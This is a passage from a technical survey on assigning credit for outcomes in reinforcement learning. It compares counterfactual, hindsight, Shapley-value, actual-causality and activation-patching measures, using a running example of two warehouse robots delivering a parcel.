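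The ratio depends on which outcome is chosen. If the final state records which way robot A is facing, it may reveal that A turned at step 8, and the ratio then makes the turn look relevant. *Would I Have Gotten That Reward?* (Meulemans et al., 2023) avoids this by measuring how the action relates to the reward, or to whatever earned it, rather than to every detail of the later state. Turning is no more common in runs that end in a delivery than in runs overall, so its ratio returns to 1.

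Harutyunyan and colleagues describe their credit as the impact of an action when everything else, including the randomness of the environment, stays the same. This description is too strong. B goes left in half of all corridor runs and in half of the successful ones, so its choice gets a credit of 0, even though going right would have failed with the trolley where it was. Both hindsight methods start from a known outcome, but they use probabilities from many runs, so they describe what usually goes with that outcome.

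### Counterfactual credit

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to asking what would have changed in this run. They distinguish "What would happen if", which can be answered with an action value, from "What would have happened if", which is about a run that has already happened.

In one example, Alice plays soccer with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is very good and scores the winning goal. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and Alice expected an even game, a standard learning rule gives each of her actions a credit of 1. By the end of the game, however, Megan's skill is clear. If a team with Megan wins 95% of its games, its average result is 0.9. Measured against that average, the win gives Alice's actions a credit of only 0.1.

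The method collects information of this kind in a summary, Φ, and compares the return with what one would expect given both the state and the summary:

credit = return − V(state, Φ)

The summary must not reveal which action the agent took. If it included the final score, for example, the expected return would equal the actual return and every action would get a credit of 0. The summary can include Megan's ability, because nothing Alice did affected it. Mesnard and colleagues prove that when the summary meets this condition, the method gives correct policy updates on average and its credit estimates are no noisier than those of the usual method.

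People who know the task can choose the summary by hand. Mesnard and colleagues mention that developers training agents for StarCraft II calculated the expected return using the opponent's private observations, which the agent couldn't see. Otherwise the program can learn a summary that helps to predict the return but carries no information about the action.

In the corridor run, the summary should include the trolley's position. With the trolley on the right, B's random choice succeeds half the time, so going left gets a credit of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Given the same information, the expected return for going right in this run is 0. If the summary leaves out the trolley, the expected return is an ordinary average again, and the method cannot distinguish what B would have met in the other corridor from what robots usually meet there.

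The figures below compare the measures without discounting. The delivery columns use an assumed 90% chance that A picks up the key, and the corridor column covers only B's choice and its immediate result.

| Measure | Key pickup | Idle turn | Clear corridor | What the measure describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | What usually follows |
| Advantage | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | What usually follows |
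| Return decomposition | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5, choice and luck together | What usually follows, as the run unfolds |
| Hindsight credit | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | What usually goes with this outcome |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | What would have changed here, if the summary includes the trolley |

Pignatelli and colleagues consider the counterfactual measure more causal than the hindsight one, but still not a satisfactory measure of causal influence. Li and colleagues write that none of these earlier methods is based on counterfactuals from a structural causal model.

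Their own method does, but it also has to fill in what nobody observed. When the recomputed run is in the same state and takes the same action as the original, the method reuses the recorded result. Otherwise, it draws a new result at random. The record and the model therefore limit how specific a counterfactual about one run can be. For example, if the trolley isn't part of the recorded state, the method can't account for the blocked right-hand corridor and will sometimes send B safely through it.

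### Tokens and turns in language models

The same problem arises when developers train language models by reinforcement learning. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and may receive a reward only when the answer is finished. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers, published through July 2026, on credit assignment in this setting.

A common training method, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and compares each result with the group's average:

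credit for every token in an answer = its reward − average reward of the group

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If two of eight answers are correct, the average score is 0.25. Each token's credit is its answer's score minus this average, so every token in a correct answer gets 0.75 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25. Discounting gives more credit to later actions, but this method gives the same credit to every token in an answer, whether it is part of the key step in a proof or a comma.

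Zhang finds that this works reasonably well for a single answer but much less well for agents, which use tools over many turns. In one software task, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run. If a run fails because of a wrong tool call at turn 3, dozens of sensible later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

Most alternatives adapt the measures described above. VinePPO has the model finish a partial answer several times and uses the share of correct endings as the state value. IGPO credits each turn with the change in the logarithm of the estimated probability of success, which is return decomposition on a different scale.

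Other methods use hindsight. According to *TreeHCA* (2026), HCAPO shows the model a successful outcome and has it estimate how probable each recorded action was given that outcome. HCAPO then rescales and limits the scores, so they are no longer exact hindsight ratios. *TreeHCA* uses the exact ratio to rank the alternative actions at a decision. When an action can only succeed or fail, this ranking matches the ranking by expected reward.

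Zhang also shows that a text record can leave even the direction of an effect open. Suppose that a hidden setting is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that an agent uses tool 0 when it is 0 and tool 1 when it is 1. The agent succeeds every time. There are at least two possible explanations:

- Tool 1 always works, and tool 0 works only when the setting is 0. Tool 1 is then better by 0.5 on average.
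- Tool 0 always works, and tool 1 works only when the setting is 1. Tool 1 is then worse by 0.5 on average.

The text records are identical in both cases, so no method can distinguish the cases using only the text, however many runs it has. Zhang proves that a comparison is sound if the researcher restores the full state from before the action, including any hidden settings, and runs both alternatives under the same conditions. Feeding the text back into the model is not enough, because the text may not contain everything that affected the result.

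### Measures made for explaining

Most of these measures were designed to speed up learning, but some researchers have designed theirs for people to inspect. Towers and colleagues (2024) start from the fact that an action value combines all future rewards in one number. If robot A's estimate for picking up the key is 0.43, a user can't tell whether A expects a reward of 1 in eight steps or a 43% chance of a reward right away. Their method, temporal reward decomposition, has the agent predict the reward at each future step separately:

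q(s, a) = E[Rₜ] + γE[Rₜ₊₁] + γ²E[Rₜ₊₂] + …

where E[R] is the expected reward at that step. For the pickup, the agent would predict a reward of 0 at every step until the last and 1 at step 10. For waiting, it would predict 0 throughout. Comparing the two lists shows the user not only that A prefers the pickup but also when A expects it to pay off.

This is a good answer to why A picked up the key. It explains little about why the parcel arrived, because the agent makes its predictions beforehand and they may be wrong. The list also shows when the reward should come, but not which of the actions in between will produce it.

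Johan Ferret, who later co-wrote the survey with Pignatelli, has treated credit assignment and interpretability as related problems. With colleagues, he developed a method called SECRET in 2021. It trains a neural network to reconstruct the rewards in a recorded run from the observations and actions. The network uses attention, which means that it gives every earlier step a weight when it predicts a reward. SECRET takes these weights as credit:

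credit for step t = sum over later rewards of (attention to step t × reward)

If the network gives the pickup a weight of 0.6 when predicting the reward at step 10, the pickup's credit is 0.6. A user can see the weights across the run. Pignatelli and colleagues report that the method helped agents learn when rewards were long delayed, and that the credit carried over to new tasks when the network had trained on a variety of tasks.

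The weights show which steps the network used for its prediction, which may not be the steps that caused the reward. The network could predict the delivery perfectly by attending only to the door opening. To find out whether the pickup mattered, someone would still have to work out what would happen without it.

### Using explanations to assign credit

*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) reverses the usual direction by using a language model's explanation of a run as credit for training another agent. In this approach, called Explanatory World Models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the record of a run, lists the earlier events that plausibly contributed to each outcome, and gives each event a weight between 0 and 1.

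A program then moves the reward to those events. It drops any event whose weight is below a threshold and divides the reward m among the rest in proportion to their weights w:

share of event c = m × w(c) / sum of the weights

If the language model has also explained event c, the program can divide c's share among c's causes in the same way, down to a chosen depth, without changing the total.

Corcoll and colleagues illustrate this with Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials to make tools. In one run, an agent received 4 points at the end for collecting wood (0.5), making a wooden sword (1.5) and collecting stone (2). At the first level, the program moves the points to these three achievements. At the second, it identifies what made each one possible and moves some of the points to placing a table and making a pickaxe. Collecting wood gets the largest share because several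 later achievements depended on it.

In the main Crafter experiment, the agents received their whole reward at the end of each run, and Corcoll and colleagues varied the maximum length of a run. They compared their method with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on its own, and with LaRe, which also uses a language model but has it help construct a new reward.

| Maximum length of a run | Average return |
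|---|---|
| 150 steps | PPO close to random play; LaRe and the explanation method close together, with the explanation method ahead |
| 300 and 500 steps | PPO close to random play; the explanation method ahead of LaRe by a growing margin |
| 1,000 steps | PPO close to random play; the explanation method at about twice the return of LaRe |

This is good evidence that explanations can make up for long delays. The experiment used only the first level of causes, so it gives no evidence for tracing the causes behind them. The agents learned well even though explanations at that level left out necessary steps. In the example run, placing the table and making the pickaxe get no credit, although the agent could not have collected stone without the pickaxe.

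Other results also show that an explanation can be useful without being accurate. In a simulated video service, users left when a hidden rule judged the recommendations too repetitive. The language model proposed that no video should share a tag with any of the previous five. This didn't match the hidden rule, but following it raised the average return from 3.8 to 6.7. Extending it to the entire session raised the return to 13.2, even though it then blocked videos that users would have accepted. The exact rule gave 15.7. The agent used the explanation to rule out actions, not to redistribute rewards, so the experiment tests the usefulness of explanations more than the credit method.

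The language model also seems to rely heavily on what it already knows. In an experiment with movie recommendations, the method did worse when Corcoll and colleagues hid the movies' titles and other descriptions. The record still showed the order of events, but the model could no longer use its general knowledge of who likes which movies. An explanation based on such knowledge can be plausible without being true of a particular user.

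The strongest evidence that the explanations were accurate comes from WordCraft, a game in which players combine items to make new ones. Corcoll and colleagues compared the language model with a program that had access to the true recipes. On the harder version of the game, agents trained on the language model's explanations did almost as well as agents trained on the true dependencies, while agents trained with LaRe barely learned. The language model probably identified many of the right steps, although agents can earn similar returns from different explanations.

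A researcher could test the explanations directly by restoring a Crafter game to the moment before a cited event, preventing that event and checking whether the achievement still followed. Corcoll and colleagues instead measured how well the agents learned. That is the right test for a training method, but it doesn't show a user whether the explanation of any one run is correct.

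## How is the effect of one element of the system measured?

Researchers separate robot A's contribution from robot B's by comparing the result with what it would have been without one of the robots. The measures differ mainly in what "without" means and in what else may change at the same time.

### Difference utility

Agogino and Tumer describe the simplest comparison, the difference utility:

D = G(z) − G(z without the element)

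Here z describes what every element does, and G(z) is the team's result, which is 1 for the delivery. Without robot A, nobody fetches the key and the result is 0, so A's difference utility is 1.

Agogino and Tumer wanted a reward with two properties that would let each element of a team learn from it. The first is alignment with the team's goal, which they call factoredness. If two situations differ only in what one element does, that element's score must rank them the same way as the team's result, G. The difference utility, D, has this property because the element's behaviour doesn't appear in its second term, so the element can raise D only by raising G.

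The second property, called learnability, is the score's sensitivity to the element's own action. It is the ratio of how strongly the score depends on this element to how strongly it depends on all the others. Giving every robot the team's result as its score produces perfect alignment but poor sensitivity in a large team. Subtracting the second term removes much of the others' influence.

Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with 100 agents who choose among five sections of a beach. A section is at its best with seven visitors, and with x visitors its total enjoyment is x·e^(−x/7). The team's result is the sum over all five sections. An agent affects only its own section, so the others cancel out:

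| Visitors on the section | Enjoyment | Enjoyment with one visitor fewer | Difference utility of each visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.58 | 2.55 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 2.55 | 2.58 | −0.02 |
| 20 | 1.15 | 1.26 | −0.11 |

The section's enjoyment hardly changes when an eighth visitor arrives, but the difference utility changes sign. In the experiments, agents reached a better total when they learned from the difference utility than when they learned from the total. Learning from their own section's enjoyment gave the worst total of the three.

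The example also shows that difference utilities don't divide a result among the agents. With 20 agents on every section, each agent has a difference utility of −0.11. These add up to −11, although total enjoyment is 5.7.

Alignment alone doesn't determine how much credit an element gets, because subtracting any amount that depends only on the other elements leaves the ranking unchanged. To call D a contribution, an explainer must therefore justify the amount subtracted, which depends on how they remove the element. Agogino and Tumer set the element's entries in z to zero, but note that zero stands for a real action in some encodings. For example, if a robot's program stores "turn left" as 0, setting its entries to zero represents the robot as turning left rather than absent.

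They also consider elements that can see only part of z. Such an element can treat everything unseen as zero or average over its possible values. With either method, the element may raise its own score while lowering the team's result. An explainer with an incomplete record has the same choice and the same risk of error.

### Two keys and the Shapley value

Since the delivery needs both robots, removing either one drops the result from 1 to 0. Each robot gets a credit of 1, and the credits add up to 2.

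Now suppose that robot B also carries a spare key, and let the two keys be the elements. If we take away A's key, B uses the spare. If we take away the spare, B uses A's key. Each key therefore gets a credit of 0, although the parcel would not have arrived if both had been missing. Philosophers call it overdetermination when an outcome has several causes and each would have been enough on its own.

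The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, always adds up correctly. It imagines the elements joining one at a time, records how much each adds when it joins, and averages over all possible orders. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the formula for element i among n elements:

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

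The sum runs over every group C that doesn't contain i. The result with only that group present is v(C), |C| is the number of its members, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those members join before i. Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to the result with every element minus the result with none.
- **Symmetry:** two elements that add the same amount to every group get the same credit.
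- **Linearity:** if a new game is a weighted sum of two games, each element's credit is the same weighted sum of its credits in the two.
- **Nullity:** an element that adds nothing to any group gets 0.

Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Those three are satisfied by giving every element an equal share, even one that contributes nothing.

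In their example, a parliament of 100 members has parties with 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two parties can pass a law and no party can do so alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The difference utility would give each party 0 when all three vote together, because any two would still win without the third.

When the delivery needs both robots, the second to join adds 1, and when either key is enough, the first to join adds 1. Each element is first in half the orders and second in the other half, so each gets 1/2 in both cases.

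With two elements, the Shapley value of one is the average of what it adds on its own and what the team loses without it. Each robot adds 0 on its own, and the team loses 1 without it. Each key adds 1 on its own, and nothing is lost without it. The Shapley value is 0.5 in both cases, but a warehouse manager deciding whether to keep a backup needs to know which case applies.

The credit also depends on what else counts as an element. If we include robot B, which must carry a key to the door, B gets 2/3 and each key gets 1/6. The keys' shares shrink because a key now contributes only in orders where B has already joined and the other key hasn't.

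The formula is also hard to use because it needs a result for every possible group. Twenty elements can form more than a million groups, and most of these never occur. In practice, researchers sample some of the orders and use a model to predict the missing results.

### Actual causes

One way to test whether something caused an outcome is to consider whether the outcome would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, shows where it fails with a well-known example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers had not. Suzy's throw therefore fails the test, although we want to call it a cause.

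Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event. It uses a structural causal model and has three conditions:

1. The proposed cause and the outcome both happened.
2. With some other variables held at suitable values, changing the proposed cause would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the proposed cause meets these conditions.

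The versions of the definition differ in the values at which they let us hold the other variables. The original 2001 version and the 2005 update allow values the variables did not actually have, subject to restrictions that rule out bystanders. Halpern's modified 2015 version only allows holding variables at their actual values.

Suppose the model of the spare-key case contains only the two keys and the door, which opens if at least one key is present. Under the older versions, each key is a cause, because the door would have depended on it if the other key had been absent. The modified version does not let us suppose that the other key is absent when we test one key. Removing both keys would have kept the door shut, so under this version the pair is the cause and each key is only part of it. When the delivery needs both robots, each robot is a cause under all three versions.

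This model omits the fact that B opened the door with A's key while the spare stayed in its compartment. This is preemption, as with the two rocks, because A's key opened the door before the spare could. We can add two variables for whether each key turned in the lock, with the spare turning only if A's key doesn't. If we hold fixed the fact that the spare never turned and then take away A's key, the door stays shut. A's key is now a cause under the modified version, and the spare is not part of any cause.

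Whether something counts as a cause therefore depends on the model. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern considers this an advantage, because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model describes the situation better. In practice, if the record doesn't show which of the two keys turned in the lock, nobody can attribute the outcome to one key rather than the other.

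The definition remains disputed. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern-Pearl versions by far the most influential, but also mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on them. In one difficult case that Halpern discusses, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison only because the antidote is there. Under all three versions, the antidote counts as a cause of the victim's survival, although the assassin would not have added poison without it. Halpern addresses this by also considering how normal each imagined situation is.

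### Degrees of responsibility

An actual cause is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number, the degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

A cause's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing this cause alone would change the outcome. Something that isn't a cause has a responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so k = 0 and each supporter has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so k = 5 and each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

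When the delivery needs both robots, each has a responsibility of 1. In the simple model of the spare-key case, we have to remove one key before the other becomes decisive, so each key has a responsibility of 1/2. Unlike the Shapley value, responsibility distinguishes the two cases.

| Measure | Delivery needs both robots | Either key is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Difference utility | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
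| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Actual cause, original and updated versions | Each robot is a cause | Each key is a cause |
| Actual cause, modified version | Each robot is a cause | Only the pair is a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

In the detailed model, the spare has a responsibility of 0, and the responsibility of A's key depends on which imagined situations we accept. It is 1 if we accept a situation where B stands at the locked door with a working spare and doesn't use it. Chockler and Halpern suggest that one might reject such situations as unreasonable. The responsibility is then 1/2, because we have to take away the spare before the outcome depends on A's key.

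They also see a use for the number in engineering. If a component has a responsibility of 1 for the system working, the system fails without it. If three components could each do the job alone, each has a responsibility of 1/3, and the system still works if any two fail.

Responsibility assumes that we know all the relevant facts. Chockler and Halpern use "blame" for the responsibility an agent should have expected, given what it knew beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10. This distinction could matter to a user who asks whether robot A was careless or only unlucky.

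There is some evidence that Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility matches how people judge. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a counting game. A version of the measure predicted participants' judgements of individual players better than a simple counterfactual test or the size of each player's counting error did.

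Some explanation research has adopted these ideas. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) applies the concepts of actual cause and responsibility to failed runs of software-controlled machines. But *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) points out that ordinary counterfactual explanations still use the but-for test, so they miss overdetermination and preemption.

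### Agents in a team

To calculate the difference utility of an agent's action, we need a default action to put in its place. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that a default is often hard to choose, and that each agent's comparison needs its own simulation. Their method, COMA, compares the action with an average over everything the agent might have done:

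credit = Q(s, u) − Σ π(u′) × Q(s, u with this agent's action changed to u′)

Here u lists all the agents' actions at that moment. The sum runs over every action u′ available to this agent, each weighted by the probability π(u′) that the agent's policy chooses it. The other agents' actions at that moment stay fixed.

When robot A has a 90% chance of picking up the key, this average gives the same credits as the advantage. Other replacements give very different ones:

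| What replaces A's action at step 2 | Credit if A picks up the key | Credit if A waits |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 1 | 0 |
| Picking up the key | 0 | −1 |
| The average over A's policy | 0.1 | −0.9 |

If waiting is the default, A can never receive blame for waiting, even when waiting causes the delivery to fail. The average avoids this problem, but like the advantage, it gives little credit for a success that was likely anyway. It also doesn't solve overdetermination. If B has a spare key, the expected return is 1 whatever A does, so A's credit is 0.

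COMA gets the Q values from a critic, a neural network that receives the full state and all agents' actions during training. In one pass, the critic estimates the value of every action an agent could take. With five agents and ten actions each, that takes 10 outputs, while a network with an output for every combination of actions would need 100,000.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small StarCraft battles in which each unit was a separate agent with a limited view. COMA did better on average than other multi-agent methods of its type, and its best agents were competitive with central controllers that had full information. As with RUDDER, better learning is only indirect evidence that the credit is right. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls COMA the canonical example of a counterfactual baseline. *An Initial Introduction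 to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as a difference reward calculated from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment, so any error in the critic carries over to the credit.

### Components of the reward

When a racing agent swerves, a single Q value doesn't show whether it wanted to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into meaningful types and have the agent learn a separate value, Q_c, for each type c. The values add up to the usual Q. To explain why the agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂, they subtract the values type by type:

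Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Suppose that robot B can take a corridor or cross the yard, and that the corridor's advantages and disadvantages are:

| Reward type | Corridor minus yard |
|---|---|
| Battery | +4 |
| Time | +3 |
| Keeping the parcel dry | +1 |
| Collisions | −5 |
| Noise | −1 |

B prefers the corridor by 2 points. Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation to shorten such a list. Its positive part is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 6, so battery and time, which total 7, are enough.

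The negative part shows why the explanation needs both advantages. Without time, the smaller advantage, only 4 points would remain. Collisions alone outweigh that, so they make up the negative part. B could therefore say that the corridor saves battery and time, which together outweigh the greater risk of a collision.

Overdetermination doesn't arise here, because the total is the sum of the rewards. If the robot's behaviour stays the same, removing one type of reward lowers the total by exactly that type's value, and the difference utility and the Shapley value agree. But the robot might behave differently without that reward, so the explainer has to decide which behaviour the values describe.

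An earlier method, HRA, learns each value as if the agent cared only about that type of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure. Directly below a treasure that would have ended the run, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall until the run ended. The separate values showed that the agent expected to collect gold later if it didn't take the treasure yet, because its value for gold assumed it would act only to collect gold.

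Their own method finds the action with the highest total value, then updates every type's value on the assumption that the agent will take that action. They prove that, when the agent stores its values in a table, each one converges to the correct value for the best overall policy. The grid world was small enough to calculate the correct values, and a neural-network version of the method came close to them, while HRA's values remained far off. Like the predictions in temporal reward decomposition, such values explain the agent's choice but not the result of a particular run.

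### Input features

Beechey and colleagues use Shapley values of input features, such as a robot's position or sensor readings, to explain an agent's behaviour, its outcomes, and predictions of those outcomes. Removing a feature means hiding its value from the agent, so they must determine what the agent would do without it.

In their example, a self-driving vehicle turns right at a junction where a sign shows the direction and distance to its destination. One version of the vehicle follows the direction and chooses at random if it can't see it. Another version turns right if it sees either the direction or the distance, and chooses at random only if it sees neither. With the whole sign in view, they behave identically. But hiding parts of the sign gives different credits for raising the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1:

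| Vehicle | Credit for direction | Credit for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Uses direction only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Can use either | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second vehicle is another case where either element alone is enough. We can't tell it apart from the first vehicle using a record of turns made with the sign in full view.

An agent's policy usually doesn't specify what to do when a feature is missing, so Beechey and colleagues average the policy over the states the agent normally visits that share the known feature values. Retraining the agent without the feature could produce a quite different agent, and a special "unknown" value works only if the agent has learned what it means.

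This is a conditional average, which uses what the known features imply about the hidden ones. A marginal average instead draws the hidden values without regard to the known ones. Suppose robot B has a camera and a radar that always agree, and each reports an obstacle half the time. B stops when the camera shows an obstacle and ignores the radar.

With a conditional average, we can infer what the camera sees from the radar reading, so each sensor gets a credit of 0.25 when B stops. With a marginal average, the camera gets 0.5 and the radar gets 0. An engineer looking for the part of the program that made B stop would want the marginal average, although it relies on impossible situations in which the sensors disagree.

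The credit also depends on what we are explaining. Suppose a vehicle at a junction follows the direction on a sign but ignores the distance, and turning the other way would have led to the destination by a route of equal length. The direction on the sign influenced the turn but not the distance travelled. The distance on the sign didn't influence the turn, but it does help an observer predict the length of the trip. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, a 2023 conference paper, shows that calculating Shapley values for an agent's value estimates explains only those predictions, not how the features affect the agent's performance.

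### Parts of a neural network

Researchers can also assign credit to parts inside a neural network. The basic tool is activation patching, which replaces the output of one part, its activation, with the output it had on another input. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with a language model that has to continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are":

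1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the activation of one part.
2. Run it on "The manager" and record how strongly it prefers "is" to "are".
3. Run it on "The manager" again, but replace that part's activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how much the preference changes.

The change is the part's credit for choosing "is". The replacement comes from a sentence that differs only in number, so the test covers only how the part handles number.

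Researchers who have no such matching sentence may instead set the activation to zero, to its average, or to a value from an unrelated text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model. Averages can be unnatural too. Mueller cites an example in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, which they never reach.

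*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows how much the choice of replacement can matter. It looks for backup heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. An attention head moves information from one position in a text to another, and a backup head takes over when another head stops working. The study replaced the output of one head at a time, ranked the heads by the effect, and scored how well the ranking picked out the backup heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with values from other texts, 0.70 with random noise and 0.75 with averages.

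Backup heads are a case of preemption. Replacing only the backup changes little because the main head is still working. Replacing only the main head understates its importance because the backups compensate. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), one study found that backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so only about 30% of the main head's contribution was visible.

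Mueller suggests replacing the parts already found and checking whether others become important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranks heads this way, and its scores rose to between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four replacements. Finding the backups therefore depended more on testing heads in combination than on the choice of replacement.

When causes are truly simultaneous, there may be no main part to find first. Mueller therefore recommends both removing a part where it is active and inserting its activation where it is inactive, because each test can detect an effect that the other misses. When the delivery needs both robots, removing one makes it fail, but adding one to an empty warehouse achieves nothing. When either of the two keys is enough, removing one changes nothing, but giving B one key when it has none makes the delivery succeed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025)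 also combines the two kinds of test to find parts that standard methods miss because either of two parts is enough.

The insertion test can also mislead, because it would give the spare key credit for opening the door even if B never used it. Similarly, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites research showing that patching can change a neural network's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway that the model wasn't using. In such cases, patching shows that a part can affect the behaviour, but not that it did so in this run.

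It is unclear how often simultaneous redundancy occurs in large language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that researchers had found backups and plenty of redundancy, but no confirmed case of parts that are each fully sufficient on their own at the same time. The effects of redundant parts usually add up at least partly, so tests of single parts can detect them.

Tracing credit through a chain of parts can also credit the wrong part. In an example Mueller takes from philosophy, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, robot A's camera may cause a detour around a spill, and the delivery may depend on that detour, but the spill deserves no credit for the parcel's arrival. Researchers have to test a part's effect on the outcome itself,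 not just on the next link in the chain, before giving it credit.

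## Can the two problems be solved together?

To credit robot A's pickup at step 2, we have to separate its effect from the effects of A's other actions and of robot B's actions. One approach is to treat each moment as a member of a team, so that measures designed for teams also apply to time. Agogino and Tumer worked this out for a single agent and found that the difference utility of a decision then equals the return from that moment on.

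### Treating states as a team

Agogino and Tumer give each state its own small learner, which they call a node. Before the run starts, every node picks one action. Whenever the agent enters a state, it takes the action that the state's node picked. The nodes therefore form a team that acts only once, and the team's result is the sum of the rewards along the agent's path.

To find a node's difference utility, we have to take its action away. Agogino and Tumer replace it with a null action, which sends the agent to a dead end where every further reward is 0. The rewards before that point stay the same, because the node had no influence on them. Subtracting them from the total leaves only the later ones:

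D = all rewards − rewards before the agent reached the node's state = rewards from that moment on

This is the undiscounted return, which Monte Carlo methods use to estimate the value of an action. If the agent visits a state more than once, the return counts from the first visit.

In Agogino and Tumer's example, there are four states in a row, and the agent can move left or right. It starts in state 2 and moves right twice. If the two rewards are 2 and 5, the nodes get these credits:

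| Node | Total reward | Total reward with the null action | Difference utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| State 2 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| State 3 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| State 4 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The agent never enters state 1 and reaches state 4 only as the run ends, so the actions of those two nodes make no difference.

The credits add up to 12, although the run earned only 7. The reward of 5 counts twice because the agent needed both moves to reach it. This is fine for learning, which only requires comparing each node's own actions with one another. But a user can't use these figures to work out how much of the 7 each move earned. The Shapley value would give state 2's node 4.5 and state 3's node 2.5, which add up to 7.

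The Shapley value still wouldn't fix the explanation. Suppose one robot made the ten-step delivery alone, including the idle turn at step 8. Replacing any of its ten actions with the null action ends the run before the reward, so each action gets a difference utility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/10. This is the equal division Minsky considered in 1961, and it gives the idle turn as much credit as the pickup.

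The problem is that the null action also removes everything the robot does afterwards. Replacing the idle turn with waiting would give that turn a credit of 0. Agogino and Tumer mention that one could define the null action differently, but their result depends on the null action ending the run.

### Credit before the run is over

Calculating a node's difference utility requires information about the rest of the run. If the node has to learn before that information is available, it must handle the actions that haven't happened yet. Agogino and Tumer apply the two approaches they use for elements that see only part of a system, and each matches a known way of assigning credit over time.

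The truncated difference utility treats all unknown actions as null. This removes every later reward, so the node gets credit only for its immediate reward. In the four-state example, the credits are 2 and 5, which add up to the correct total. But in the delivery example, the same method would give all the credit to step 10 and none to the pickup.

This is the same as using a discount factor of 0, which Agogino and Tumer call clearly unacceptable in most tasks. The flaw is harder to see in a team, where the truncated utility had looked promising because it is very sensitive to the element's own action, even though it isn't aligned with the team's goal. They consider the equivalence useful in practice because a weakness that is hard to see in one problem may be obvious in the other.

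The estimated difference utility replaces the unknown rewards with their expected value, using earlier runs. This matches Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates its estimates after every step:

credit = immediate reward + highest Q value in the next state

The formula uses the highest value because the node has no information about which action the next node selected. As the agent explores less, the next node is more likely to have selected the action with that value.

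That guess is useful for learning, but it can be wrong when used to explain a run. If state 3 had another action worth 9 that the agent did not take, state 2's node would get a credit of 2 + 9 = 11, even though the run earned 7.

### Several agents over several steps

The discussion so far has assumed a single agent. To include more, Agogino and Tumer propose one node for every combination of agent and state, so ten robots in a warehouse with 500 grid squares would need 5,000 nodes. In principle, this turns the combined problem into a purely structural one, but the null action works less simply than it does with one agent.

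With a single agent, the null action brings every later reward to 0. In a team, the other agents carry on and may still earn something. The difference utility becomes:

D = sum over later steps of (team's reward − team's reward without this agent)

Agogino and Tumer give no general formula for what the rest of the team would have earned without the agent. The answer depends on the task, so someone has to work it out for each one.

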